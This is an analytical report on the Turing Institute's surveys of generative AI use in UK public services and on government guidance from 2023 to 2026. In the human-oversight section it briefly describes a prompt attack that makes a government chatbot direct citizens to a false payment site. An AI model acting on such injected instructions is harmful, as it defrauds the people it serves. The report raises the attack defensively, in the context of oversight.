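# Saba Esnaashari and colleagues' advice on generative AI in UK public services

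## The 2023 survey and its call for clear guidance

Saba Esnaashari is a data scientist who studies how public services use artificial intelligence. She works in the public policy programme of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Since 2023 she and her colleagues have surveyed people in hospitals, schools, universities, councils and other public bodies about the AI they use at work. Much of this research is about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request. In their papers, they advise government and public employers on guidance, training, responsibility and who should supply the software.

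Terrapinn's speaker page for Saba Esnaashari lists two degrees in computer science and a master's in economics from University College London. Her other projects at the Turing include a tool that helps civil servants analyse responses to public consultations.

The advice appears in five papers, and Esnaashari's place in the author list varies. She is third of six on *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024), which reported the 2023 survey. She is seventh of eight on *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024), which estimated how many government transactions software could handle, and last of seven on *Mapping the Potential* (Hashem, Bright and colleagues, 2025), a report on working time. She is first on *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems* (Esnaashari,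 Hashem and colleagues, 2025), a survey of doctors, and on *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ten countries. Author order does not show who thought of which recommendation, so each paper's advice belongs to all its authors jointly.

### Adoption without procurement

When a public body acquires software, managers usually define a problem, procurement staff choose a supplier and sign a contract, and technicians install the product before a nurse or social worker sees it. At some point in this process, someone has reason to ask where the data will go and who is responsible for mistakes.

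ChatGPT ran in a browser and its basic version was free, so a teacher could try it on a lesson plan the day she heard of it, without waiting for her school to buy or approve it. Researchers call this bottom-up adoption, meaning that staff start using a tool on their own initiative. A sanctioned tool, by contrast, is one the employer has approved and provides under its own contract and data terms. For example, NHS England announced in 2026 that 505,000 staff would get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for drafting documents and analysing data. A clinician who opens a personal chatbot account accepts the chatbot company's consumer terms instead, and the hospital may never find out.

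AI can enter the same workplace through both staff and employers. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, commissioned interviews with 17 of them in 2024. According to *Understanding doctors' experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*, those who used generative AI had generally sought it out and decided for themselves how to fit it into their practice, while employers had often introduced the diagnostic and decision-support systems.

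Bright and colleagues thought that tools staff choose for themselves might be better received than systems imposed on them, because earlier research had found that public servants value discretion and that the people they serve can benefit from it. The researchers also worried that adoption would become "somewhat chaotic", with staff using the same tool in different ways and perhaps undermining public bodies' duty to treat people equally.

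Esnaashari and colleagues inferred the bottom-up pattern. They asked respondents whether they used generative AI and which system they used, but not who had supplied it. Of the 209 users, 132 (63%) named ChatGPT, while only 5% named the runner-up, Google's Bard. This is consistent with people opening consumer accounts, though some may have had their employer's approval.

### What 938 people answered

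The team ran the survey online in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. They recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to complete questionnaires, and accepted adults in the UK who worked in the NHS, schools, universities, social care or the emergency services. After an attention check, 938 respondents remained, two-thirds of them women and 84% living in England.

Respondents read definitions of generative AI, decision-support AI and perceptive AI. Decision-support AI predicts, recommends or prioritises to inform a decision, as in hospital triage. Perceptive AI processes images or sound, as in facial recognition. Generative AI was already the most common, used by 22% of respondents, compared with 10% for decision-support and 9% for perceptive systems. In a later UK sample, from March 2025, 55% used generative AI.

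Use of generative AI varied by workplace, from 36% in universities and 31% in schools to 17% in the NHS, 12% in the emergency services and 11% in social care. Across the whole sample, 45% knew that generative AI was being used in their area of work, and roughly half of them used it themselves. Almost 60% of users used it daily or weekly. Users drafted emails, wrote reports, made lesson materials and got help with code. Men were about 50% more likely than women to use it, and people under 30 were about three times as likely as people over 60.

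The opinion questions need more care, because different people answered different ones. In an appendix, Bright and colleagues set out the routing:

| Statement | Who answered | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| I trust the outputs of the generative AI systems I use | Generative AI users (209) | 61% |
| My workplace has clear guidance on generative AI | Generative AI users (209) | 32% |
| I understand who is accountable for the outputs | Users of any of the three kinds of AI (306) | 53% |
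| I am concerned that AI will replace my job | Everyone (938) | 16% |
| We are missing opportunities to use AI in public services | Everyone (938) | 76% |

In the abstract, Esnaashari and colleagues write that a minority of "respondents" felt there was clear guidance. They repeat this loose wording in the introduction to their 2026 paper but correctly write "UK users" in the discussion. Only 209 of the 938 respondents saw the statement, and 32% of them agreed with it. That is about 67 people, or 7% of the full sample. Even if the 209 were a perfectly random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. The remaining 68% did not necessarily disagree, since they could also choose a neutral answer or "I don't know".

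Esnaashari and colleagues discuss the 53% accountability figure as a finding about generative AI users, but respondents who used more than one kind of AI answered about whichever they used most. Some may therefore have been thinking of a triage system rather than generative AI.

The 61% figure measures users' confidence, not the quality of the outputs. People who distrust a chatbot presumably stop using it, so they drop out of the group that answers. In Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025), more than 40% of public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs reported encountering errors at work caused by generative AI tools. Those respondents were different people, answering two years later, so the two percentages can't be directly compared, but errors were evidently common enough that a user's trust should not have been the only check.

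### How far a Prolific sample can go

In the slides *Regulating the future*, Bright (2023) called the work a "scoping survey" and stressed that it was "not representative". People who sign up for paid online questionnaires are probably more comfortable with new software than their colleagues, which would raise the usage figures. The team also knew where respondents worked but not what they did there, so someone who worked in a school might run its payroll. One respondent who praised ChatGPT was an IT technician using it for customer support.

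The sample's mix of workplaces also raises the headline 22%, separately from any effect of who joins Prolific. Universities had the highest use of any group, and they are overrepresented. The sample includes 187 people from universities and 228 from the NHS, although the NHS employs several times as many people. I would trust the gaps between workplaces more than the overall figure.

The survey of doctors, which Bright presents in the slides as the follow-up, allows a rough check. Esnaashari and colleagues contacted a random sample of about 30,000 doctors from the UK medical register, and 929 completed the questionnaire in December 2023 and January 2024. After weighting, 16% had used generative AI in the previous year, close to the 17% among NHS staff on Prolific. This is mildly reassuring, but most NHS staff are not doctors, and only about 3% of those contacted took part, so enthusiasts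 may have been more likely to respond to that survey too.

### The expected day a week

In the 2023 paper, NHS respondents said that administration took up almost 50% of their week, and they thought that AI, properly used, could bring this below 30%. That would save about one day in a five-day week. Bright and colleagues suggested that this would make a powerful case for a four-day week at current levels of output.

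Respondents estimated the time saving themselves, and nobody measured it. They moved a slider to show how much of their week went on administration, then said whether AI could reduce it. Only those who answered yes used a second slider to estimate the size of the reduction. The average therefore depends on how everyone else was counted, which Esnaashari and colleagues do not explain. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of NHS staff had answered no or not sure, and that the average cut of two-fifths came from the other 70%. Counting the 30% as expecting no reduction would lower the estimated saving from one day a week to about 0.7 of a day.

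In a later trial, more than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organisations tried Copilot, and NHS England reported that it could save an average of 43 minutes per person per day, or about three and a half hours over five days. Participants reported their own savings, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings*. The benefit also depends on how people use the time they save. Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026) recommends ways to turn the time saved by AI note-taking into benefits for patients, staff and services.

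The 2023 figure is good evidence that NHS staff found their paperwork excessive and had high hopes of AI, but it is not a sound basis for a budget.

### The advice

Bright and colleagues wanted generative AI rolled out more widely because users reported good results, while uptake in some professions was still only around 10%. They sensibly acknowledged that some jobs may not suit the tools, and that surveys of the public had found worry about AI replacing professional judgement, in hiring for instance. A more basic objection is that these users had chosen to use the tools, so a lecturer finding ChatGPT handy for drafting, for example, is weak evidence of what a paramedic would gain.

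They also wrote that the public sector "urgently needs to develop more systematic methods" in place of disorganised uptake. They did not describe these methods or say which work should fall to ministries and which to employers. The advice is in tension with their suggestion that staff were so optimistic because they could fit the tool to their own needs. An employer who prescribes one product for five approved tasks is being systematic, but may remove what staff liked. Providing a sanctioned tool and leaving staff some freedom in how to use it would ease this tension, though the 2023 paper does not propose it.

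If a chatbot puts a false statement into a letter to a patient, the fault might lie with the nurse who sent it, the hospital that allowed it or the company that built the model. Staff could not always tell who was responsible, and Esnaashari and colleagues thought that this uncertainty, together with unclear guidance, might be holding back uptake of generative AI. Clear lines of responsibility are the obvious remedy, but the researchers did not say where to draw them.

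Finally, Bright and colleagues warned that if public servants come to depend on generative AI for routine administration, a few companies could gain a "stranglehold" over the productivity of governments. They pointed to BLOOM, an openly available language model, as a sign that others could build such systems too. Government would have to decide whether to invest in its own models, with support from open-source technology, or buy from technology companies. They did not recommend either option or estimate what it would cost. Their own data give the concern some support, since so many users had named a single company's product.

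The paper appeared in the journal *Digital Government: Research and Practice* in 2025, and its discussion seems to have changed little from the January 2024 text. Esnaashari and colleagues cite the 2025 version for the argument about personal agency, the four-day week and the closing question of whether to build or buy, all of which are in the earlier text.

### From unclear guidance to government guidance

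Bright and colleagues report a lack of guidance from employers, complain that uptake is happening "without clear guidelines", and call for systematic methods. They never quite recommend that government publish a document, and the 32% is not in itself a request for one. Concluding that government should publish one takes extra steps, some of which the survey supports better than others.

Users judged a statement about their workplace, which for these respondents meant a hospital, school, university, care provider or emergency service. Any of these can write its own rules about ChatGPT without waiting for ministers. Central government had issued guidance to civil servants in June 2023, and the Department for Education had published its own for schools. Bright and colleagues cite both and wonder whether professionals knew about them, but their questionnaire named no document. A user who disagreed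 with the statement might have had an employer that had issued no guidance, one that had issued vague guidance, or one with a clear policy that the user had not read. A new national document would help most where the employer had issued nothing, and hardly at all where a clear policy had gone unread.

The suggestion that unclear guidance holds back uptake is even weaker, because the survey put the question about guidance only to people who already used generative AI. This left out anyone whom unclear guidance had deterred. The survey did find about 140 people who used the tools even though they would not say their workplace had clear guidance. To me, this looks more like an argument about safety than about uptake.

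There is still a decent case for central guidance. Thousands of schools and care providers face the same questions about personal data and false outputs, and few have lawyers to answer them. The government had also been gathering its own evidence. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO, 2025) described six months of surveys and interviews in 2023 and 2024 with more than 150 people from over 20 departments, which fed into the Generative AI Framework for HM Government. The Framework appeared on 18 January 2024, fifteen days after the date on the Turing paper, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to that paper.

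When the Turing team asked UK public sector staff about the published Framework in March 2025, 8% had heard of it. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of the 598 general practitioners they surveyed used software that writes up consultations, and still described its adoption as happening "without clear regulation and implementation guidance".

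## What government guidance told staff, 2023 to 2026

The UK government published its *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023), a document of a few pages, on 29 June 2023, more than four months before the Turing team ran its first survey. The government encouraged staff to explore tools such as ChatGPT but told them: "Never put sensitive information or personal data into these tools." It also barred them from entering classified material or anything that would reveal the government's intentions before it had made them public. It set these limits because it had no oversight of what a company did with text that staff typed into a website.

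The guidance told staff to consider "three Hows": how the system would use their question, how its answer might mislead them, and how such a tool works (by picking plausible words). Officials could ask for background on how a country measures its greenhouse gas emissions, or for a summary of a published article for a briefing, but they could not have ChatGPT draft a paper on a change of policy, because the prompt would reveal the change. One heading ruled out "authoring messages and summarising facts to others", but the reason given beneath it applied only to putting confidential material, or data whose owner had not agreed to this, into a public tool. A civil servant who wanted help with a harmless email, as many users in the Turing survey did, could have read the guidance as either allowing or forbidding it.

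The UK government published its *Generative AI Framework for HMG* in January 2024. In it, the government's chief technology officer, David Knott, called the framework "necessarily incomplete and dynamic". Under its ten principles, staff should know what generative AI is and where it fails, use it lawfully and ethically, keep it secure, maintain meaningful human control, manage a system through its whole life, choose the right tool, be open and collaborative, involve procurement colleagues from the start, have the necessary skills, and follow their own organisation's policies.

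The UK government (2025) published the Playbook on 10 February 2025, keeping the ten principles but extending them from generative AI to all AI. The Playbook added sections on user research, business cases and managing risk, and moved the technical advice on building systems into separate articles and courses. Both documents list the Alan Turing Institute among their contributing organisations, but these lists don't link any passage to Esnaashari or the staff surveys.

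### Civil servants first

The Government Digital Service, which absorbed the Central Digital and Data Office in early 2025, found in its research for these documents that staff outside digital jobs wanted clear and consistent guidance. It also found that a single case study or presentation had sometimes changed a person's attitude to AI. Some participants thought "AI" meant little more than chatbots. The participants came from government departments, which are very different workplaces from primary schools.

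The first guidance addressed civil servants. The government described the Framework as guidance for them and for people working in government organisations, and most of its advice concerns teams that plan, buy or build a system. The Playbook's foreword extends the audience to "public sector organisations", but the Playbook is still often written for a project team with lawyers and a procurement department to consult.

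Most people in the Turing surveys were teachers, health workers, council staff and others who work for the public but are not civil servants. A head teacher could still use the ten principles, and the NHS contributed to both the Framework and the Playbook. The Department for Education is listed as a contributor to the Playbook but not to the Framework. These workers' awareness of the Framework is therefore low partly because government was not writing for them. This is still a problem if ministers want one set of principles to reach the whole public sector.

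### Which tools, and with what data

In the Framework, the UK government mostly handled public chatbots by warning people about them. Staff had to follow their organisation's policies and read the terms of service, because the provider might use or even publish whatever they typed. Organisations that allowed these tools would have to rely on training people in what not to enter.

The UK government was blunter in the Playbook, which says staff using public AI applications "must not enter official information" unless it has already been published or cleared for publication. This is easier to apply than the 2023 rule because officials no longer have to decide whether an unpublished document is sensitive. The older page also included a warning not to paste in work documents, but it was in the middle of an explanation of how chatbots learn and was missing from the page's summary.

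The rule greatly limits how frontline workers can use public chatbots. A teacher can ask one for a lesson plan on volcanoes. But if her school followed the Playbook, she could not paste in a pupil's report to improve the wording, even after deleting the name, because the report would still be unpublished. Staff who work mostly with unpublished records would need an approved tool to use AI with most of their material.

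Approved tools carry risks too. In one scenario in the Framework, a department adds a language model to its internal search engine. An employee asks how to apply for compassionate leave, and the system replies with the names of colleagues on leave and their reasons. The remedy is to limit each search to files the employee has permission to open, so that the model never receives any others. The Playbook added a warning about transcription tools that join online meetings and silently upload the recording. It advises hosts to check who is attending and announce that nobody may use such third-party tools.

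The 2023 Turing survey showed that ChatGPT was by far the most common product, which makes a rule about public tools worth having. It did not establish what people typed into ChatGPT, so nobody can use the survey to estimate how often staff broke the rule.

### Training

The Framework lists six sets of learning resources on Civil Service Learning, the government's internal training site: an introduction, risks and ethics, tools, prompt writing, strategy and governance, and a technical curriculum. It sorts learners into five groups, from beginners to senior civil servants. One group is policy and operational staff, who mainly use generative AI to find information and produce text.

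The UK government kept the five groups in the Playbook and added courses on other kinds of AI. It also reminded managers that every civil servant can take up to five days of learning a year, and suggested giving data and digital staff a safe space to experiment. It told staff that they "should take the free AI courses" but did not make this a condition of using the tools, so a department could give everyone an AI assistant before anyone had started a course.

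The larger gap is again that government offered these courses to civil servants, not to workers such as nurses and council social workers. These workers depend on whatever training their own employer, regulator or professional body provides. The later Turing studies contain much more about training than the 2023 survey did.

### Telling the public

Government asked for two kinds of openness: a public record of the systems an organisation uses, and a label on what the systems produce.

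The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) dates from November 2021. Under it, an organisation fills in a form explaining what a tool does, how it works and why the organisation uses it, and the form goes into a public repository. The Framework said that public bodies "should" use the standard. In February 2024, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, ministers announced that it would become a requirement for central departments. The Playbook now says that departments and the arm's-length bodies in scope are "required to use" it. Arm's-length bodies are public organisations that work at some distance from ministers, such as the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency. Councils and the rest of the public sector may use the standard voluntarily.

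The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. In *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the Government Digital Service gave examples including a system that selects garages for inspectors to visit and Camden Council's tool for identifying tenants who are falling behind with rent. The same month, it released a fourth version of the form, which separates the data used to develop a model from the data the model processes in use and is better suited to ready-made language models.

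The number of published records has grown quickly:

- The repository held 59 records in early May 2025, of which the team had added 53 over the previous year.
- By the end of 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. This excluded their arm's-length bodies.
- The article *Designing transparency for government AI*, published on the OECD's AI website in 2026, put the total at 125.
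- Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an independent and undated collection, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

Departments met the target, but government measured them against a list of tools they had drawn up themselves. The count does not treat a tool as missing if nobody identified it or if it arrived after March 2025. It covers only departments, so it also leaves out many of the bodies that people deal with most. The Government Digital Service's roadmap lists an evaluation for March 2026 of whether the records improve public understanding and trust, but gives no results.

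The standard was also never designed to capture AI use that staff start on their own. A department's inventory would not include a housing officer's use of a personal chatbot account to draft letters. The public register and the Turing surveys therefore cover mostly separate uses of AI, and a resident could learn little from even a complete register about how an officer wrote the letter she received.

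The guidance on labelling comes closer to this everyday use. The 2023 guidance told civil servants to cite the tool in a footnote, with its web address, even when they had made small changes to the text. In the Framework and the Playbook, government asked organisations to identify automated replies clearly and offered nearly identical wording for a chatbot to display: "this response has been written by an automated AI chatbot". It also asked staff to signpost AI-generated content more generally. Neither text sets a threshold for how much rewriting makes a chatbot's draft the officer's own letter, so readers had to decide for themselves in what is probably the most common case.

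The Turing team surveyed staff about their own use and views, so its results cannot show whether members of the public notice such labels or trust an organisation more for using them.

### Public engagement

The Framework told project teams to identify the community groups, charities and academics with an interest in their work and have "a clear plan for engaging and communicating" with them from the start. The UK government strengthened this in the Playbook, which says teams "must understand people's needs and priorities" through user research and public engagement, including with underrepresented people and those most likely to suffer harm. But the same sentence includes the qualifier "as appropriate", and elsewhere teams should engage with civil society "where possible", so teams can comply without meeting anyone outside their own organisation.

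The Playbook also mixes two purposes for public engagement, and a benefits claimant at a public meeting would want to know which one it serves. It tells teams to learn what people value and worry about, which could change or stop a project. But government also describes engagement as crucial "to dispel fears" and to build understanding of AI's benefits.

The staff surveys contain very little on this subject. In the 2023 paper, Bright and colleagues relied instead on a survey of public attitudes by the Turing and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies how data and AI affect society. The second wave, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covered 3,513 UK residents. Of these, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first wave. The Playbook cites a government survey from December 2023, in which people's comfort with AI depended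 heavily on what it was for.

These surveys support having rules and paying attention to context. They are weaker evidence for consulting people on each project, since someone can want a strong regulator without wanting to discuss their council's chatbot. The better argument for consultation is that people who have used a service know where it goes wrong. A national questionnaire will not reveal that a particular form confuses carers.

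### Human oversight

In the Framework, the UK government asked for "an appropriately trained and qualified person" to review what a tool produced, and for validation of every decision its outputs had influenced. In the Playbook's equivalent principle, it asks that "humans validate any high-risk decisions influenced by AI", which is narrower. If a council officer used a chatbot's summary to choose which of two routine visits to make first, her choice would have needed validation under the older principle but probably not under the newer one. Some narrowing makes sense because the Playbook also has to cover weather forecasting and passport gates, but someone now has to decide which decisions are high-risk.

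The two texts assign responsibility in the same way. The person using the tool must check its output, each project should have a named senior owner, and final responsibility "always rests with the public organisation". This settles much of what Bright and colleagues had left open. If a letter to a patient contains a false statement, the nurse should have caught it, the hospital is responsible for it, and the contract determines what the supplier owes. The 2023 survey is decent evidence that staff needed this guidance, but it does not show whether they were checking outputs. The government acknowledged in the Framework that checking takes time, and this reduces the time saved by using the tool.

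A public chatbot answers in seconds, so nobody can read each reply before it goes out. In both documents, human control therefore comes before and after the conversation. The team tests the product fully before launch, keeps checking it in service, and gives users a way to report a bad answer, which should lead to a human review. The Framework used "must" for the testing, where the Playbook uses "should".

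Under these arrangements, users can report only the errors they notice, and someone who receives a fluent but wrong answer about a benefit may simply go without the money. In the Framework's security section, officials also considered a deliberate attack, in which a prompt makes a government chatbot direct people to a false payment site. They rated this kind of attack as highly likely and conceded that no combination of filters and instructions could guarantee to stop it. They also wanted citizens to have the option of being referred to a person. The closest equivalent in the Playbook's ethics section is a way to contact the team responsible for the system, "where possible", which is less useful to someone who needs her claim sorted out.

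Both documents cite Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation, which barred most fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced that article, so the Playbook's account, written in February 2025, is out of date. The Act allows more such decisions, with safeguards including a right to human intervention, but keeps tighter limits on those based on sensitive data such as health records.

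### After the Playbook

The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), updated on 18 December 2025, sits alongside the Playbook. Its seven principles are transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. Project teams record their answers in a self-assessment tool as they go. The government again wrote mainly for people who design, buy or run systems, though it encouraged operational staff to read the framework too. The government also asked for disclosure when AI has produced an output, for internal as well as external uses.

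Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that buyers question suppliers before signing a contract. Buyers could ask how often and under what conditions a language model produces made-up facts, and whether anyone has tested the system on different demographic groups. Nobody asks these questions for a care worker who opens a free account, which is a good practical argument for approved tools.

The Government Digital Service has also tried to make the guidance easier to find. In May 2025 it launched the AI Knowledge Hub, an online collection of guidance, tools and examples, according to its *Guidance for AI adoption*. In July it invited outside specialists to apply for a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which it planned to convene for the first time in March 2026. It also planned an interactive version of the ethics framework and a revision of the Playbook's advice on buying AI, both for April 2026.

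The Playbook briefly introduces AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In April 2025 the government added four papers on agents to its companion series, *AI Insights* (2025), which gives technical and practical advice on building AI systems. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) on 31 March 2026 but said it was not an indication of policy. The technology trade association techUK (2026) reported in January that the government was planning to pilot an optional assistant for jobseekers, built with Anthropic, as part of wider work on agents.

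Advice to check a draft before sending it assumes that a person sends it, but an agent may send the email or change the record itself. In the withdrawn Framework's scenario about a chatbot inside a department, a model's responses "must not automatically lead to destructive or irreversible actions", and a person must review the action first. For a school or clinic deciding what to let an agent do, this rule is more useful than a general call for meaningful human control.

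## Training, responsibility and suitable tasks: the studies published in 2024 and 2025

Government guidance relies on a trained person to check what AI produces. When the Turing team surveyed doctors, few thought they had enough training to understand their responsibilities when using AI. The team also studied which public sector tasks suit AI.

### What doctors knew

The General Medical Council supported the survey of doctors. Esnaashari and colleagues received answers from 929 doctors, only about 3% of those contacted. They weighted the answers by age, gender, registration status and where each doctor had qualified, so that groups with few replies counted for their proper share. This weighting could not correct for differences in doctors' interest in AI. Interested doctors probably knew more about AI than their colleagues, so if they were also more likely to reply, the true level of training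 may have been even lower than the survey found.

Only 12% of the doctors agreed that they had received sufficient training to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI, and 70% disagreed. The 71% who had not used AI in the previous year may have had little need for training, but 57% of those who had used it also disagreed.

Many doctors were also unsure who would be responsible if someone made a wrong decision involving an AI system. Only 30% said they understood this, while 51% said they did not. Among AI users, 37% said they understood. Bright and colleagues' 2023 survey found that 53% of AI users were confident about who was accountable, but it used different wording and covered different professions. A course can teach doctors their own duties, but it can't settle how a hospital and a software supplier should share the blame.

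### Two kinds of AI

Doctors who used AI also answered questions about the system they used most. For 126 of them this was a diagnostic decision-support system, such as software that helps analyse brain scans after a stroke. For 113 it was generative AI.

| Statement | Decision-support users: agree | Decision-support users: disagree | Generative AI users: agree | Generative AI users: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
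| I have received sufficient training on the system | 56% | 17% | 15% | 45% |
| I understand how to raise concerns about it | 44% | 31% | 20% | 44% |
| If appropriate, I could explain its outputs to patients | 70% | 8% | 34% | 16% |
| It has increased my productivity | 45% | 23% | 62% | 9% |
| It improves my clinical decisions | 62% | 11% | 19% | 26% |

The groups are small, and 15% of the generative AI users is only about 17 doctors. Even so, the gap of 41 percentage points in training is very unlikely to be due to chance. With simple random samples of this size, its margin of error would be about 11 points.

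This comparison is the paper's best argument for training. Employers had often introduced the decision-support systems, and a hospital that buys software can arrange training along with it, but nobody arranges training for a doctor who opens ChatGPT on her own. More than half of decision-support users felt sufficiently trained, so low levels of training are avoidable in medical AI.

The tools also differ in how many jobs they do, which training cannot change. Software that looks for strokes does one job, so a short course can cover most of what a user needs. A doctor might use a chatbot to draft a letter and later to suggest a diagnosis, and has to look for different mistakes each time.

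The figures on explaining outputs are weaker evidence, because half of the generative AI users gave a neutral answer or chose "not applicable", and only 16% said they could not explain the outputs. The question does not apply to every use of the technology. For example, a doctor who uses ChatGPT to prepare a presentation has no output to explain to a patient.

### Does training improve practice?

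Esnaashari and colleagues found that doctors who had received training were more likely to say they knew how to raise concerns, and reported being more open with patients. They concluded that healthcare needs guidelines and training programmes. They did not say what a course should contain, who should run it or whether doctors should have to pass it before using a tool.

The link between training and better practice is a correlation, and training may not be the cause. A hospital that runs courses probably also has someone doctors can report faults to, and a doctor there might know about this person without having attended a course. Careful doctors may also be more likely to sign up for training. And the doctors described their own understanding, which doesn't show whether they would catch a mistake. To test the effect of training, a hospital could train a random half of its departments first,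 then give all of them the same AI-drafted letters with planted errors and count how many errors each group found.

A later survey of general practitioners (GPs) shows how misleading such correlations can be. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that GPs whose employers had trained them were more likely to use generative AI, but so were the few whose employers had prohibited it. The bans presumably did not cause the use. Some practices may have banned chatbots after discovering that doctors were already using them, and others may have introduced training for the same reason.

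There is still a good case for basic training, because teaching a doctor to keep patients' details out of a public chatbot costs little and is very unlikely to do harm. But an employer considering a long compulsory course would want better evidence than this survey can provide.

### Seventeen confident doctors

In follow-up interviews for the GMC between August and October 2024, 17 doctors from the survey seemed much more confident. They felt they understood their professional responsibilities and accepted responsibility for every decision AI had informed. According to the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, those who used generative AI knew not to enter confidential information, so they left out personal details and asked it for templates instead.

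This does not show that doctors in general had become better informed since the survey. The interviewers chose doctors who had used AI, and all but one still did. The interviewers were also working for the doctors' regulator, and few doctors would tell them about pasting a patient's notes into ChatGPT.

Many of the interviewees said they would override an AI system if necessary. In the Turing survey, as Healthcare Leader reported, only 1% of doctors said they would follow the AI's judgement if they disagreed with it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a doctor has to notice a mistake before she can disagree with it. A tired doctor who has not yet formed her own opinion is more likely to miss one, and the interviewees worried about over-reliance and loss of skill.

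Some interviewees did not know whether software they used counted as AI, so the survey's estimate that 29% of doctors had used AI may be too low. Trainers might first have to tell staff which of their systems contain AI. Despite their confidence, the doctors thought the profession needed more education on how to use AI and on its ethics and security. They also wanted regulators to clarify risks and responsibilities.

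### Training since the survey

Other surveys of doctors found a shortage of training. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (Kharko, Locher and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of 1,006 GPs surveyed in early 2024 wanted more training in generative AI. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,005 GPs in January 2025, and 95% said their employer had given them no training in generative AI. Most employers had apparently neither encouraged nor prohibited its use.

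The 95% figure is less serious than it looks, partly because only a quarter of these GPs used generative AI in their clinical work. Partners or principals made up 44% of the sample, and they typically run their practices, so they may have no employer to train them. The question also left out courses that GPs had found elsewhere, and the NHS offered some online.

A year later, Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed a similar sample for *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* and found that use had roughly doubled, to 52%. Some of the increase may come from Heidi Health, a tool that writes up consultations. 242 GPs reported using it, up from 44 the year before. The researchers argued that training had not kept pace, but they based this partly on their earlier surveys.

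Hospital doctors reported similar problems. The Royal College of Physicians published results from June 2025 in *'The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI'* (2026). Of the doctors who responded, 79% said they needed training in clinical AI tools and 66% had no access to it. Of 305 UK physicians, 69% used personal access to tools such as ChatGPT for clinical questions. The college wanted the NHS to provide approved tools, guidance and education faster.

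The college emailed 18,808 members and fellows, and 541 of them, again about 3%, answered its question about barriers to AI. None of these surveys gives a precise national figure for training. But the doctors who answered were probably more interested in AI than average, and most of them still lacked training.

### Automating government transactions

Training is of limited use if staff use AI for unsuitable work. In 2024 Straub and colleagues estimated how many of central government's dealings with the public could be processed with the help of software. According to the paper's statement of contributions, all eight authors, including Esnaashari, helped to assign tasks to services, while Straub, Hashem and Bright interpreted the results and drafted the text.

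The team identified 377 online services, which handled about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these were checks on whether a vehicle was taxed. The researchers set aside simple look-ups like these and focused on 201 services that require a decision, such as issuing an urgent passport. Those services accounted for about 143 million transactions.

For each service, the researchers used an international list of 193 tasks to identify what government had to do, then classified each task as routine or non-routine. They considered a service highly automatable if at least three-quarters of its tasks were routine. Such services accounted for 84% of the 143 million transactions. Saving one minute on each of those 120 million transactions would free about two million hours, or roughly 1,200 years of full-time work.

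The minute saved per transaction is an assumption, since nobody timed any transactions. The team also gave every task equal weight because it had no data on how long each one took. An application with eight tasks, six of them filing and checking details, would score 75% even if the other two, deciding whether the applicant qualifies and explaining a refusal, took up most of the official's time. The researchers also did not know how much government had already automated. All the driving licence agency's services came out as highly automatable, but AI may not save a minute per transaction there if the agency's computers already do the routine steps.

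Straub and colleagues did not think AI could directly replace the staff who provide these services, but they hoped it would free those staff for work that needs judgement and discretion. Jon Richards of the public service union Unison was more wary, and in Computer Weekly he warned employers against using AI just to save money through more cuts and redundancies.

### Forty-one per cent of working time

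The next study used data on how long tasks take. In February 2024, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked public sector workers to keep diaries on days they worked, recording their main activity in each ten-minute period. It received 3,005 usable diaries from 1,915 people and weighted them to match the public sector workforce.

Hashem and colleagues used these diaries for their 2025 report, *Mapping the Potential*. They divided public sector work into 91 activities and scored each between 0 and 1 for its exposure to generative AI (Werner, *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, 2025). The scores took account of an activity's complexity, how much it involved dealing with people and how much errors mattered. The team adapted its rubric from one that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 to study the effects of language models on jobs. According to the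 UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025), a score indicates how much generative AI could reduce the time an activity takes.

The team combined the scores with the diaries and estimated that public sector workers spent about 41% of their time on activities that generative AI could support. The share ranged from 33% in healthcare to 49% in education. It was 38% for frontline workers and 46% for others. Much healthcare work involves direct contact with patients, while teachers spend a good deal of time preparing lessons.

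In a 37-hour week, 41% is about 15 hours. AI could support that work but would not save that much time, because a teacher who asks for a worksheet, for example, still has to describe what she wants, read the result and correct it. The 15 hours is only an illustration, because the ONS did not adjust the diaries for working patterns and warned against converting its daily averages into weekly totals.

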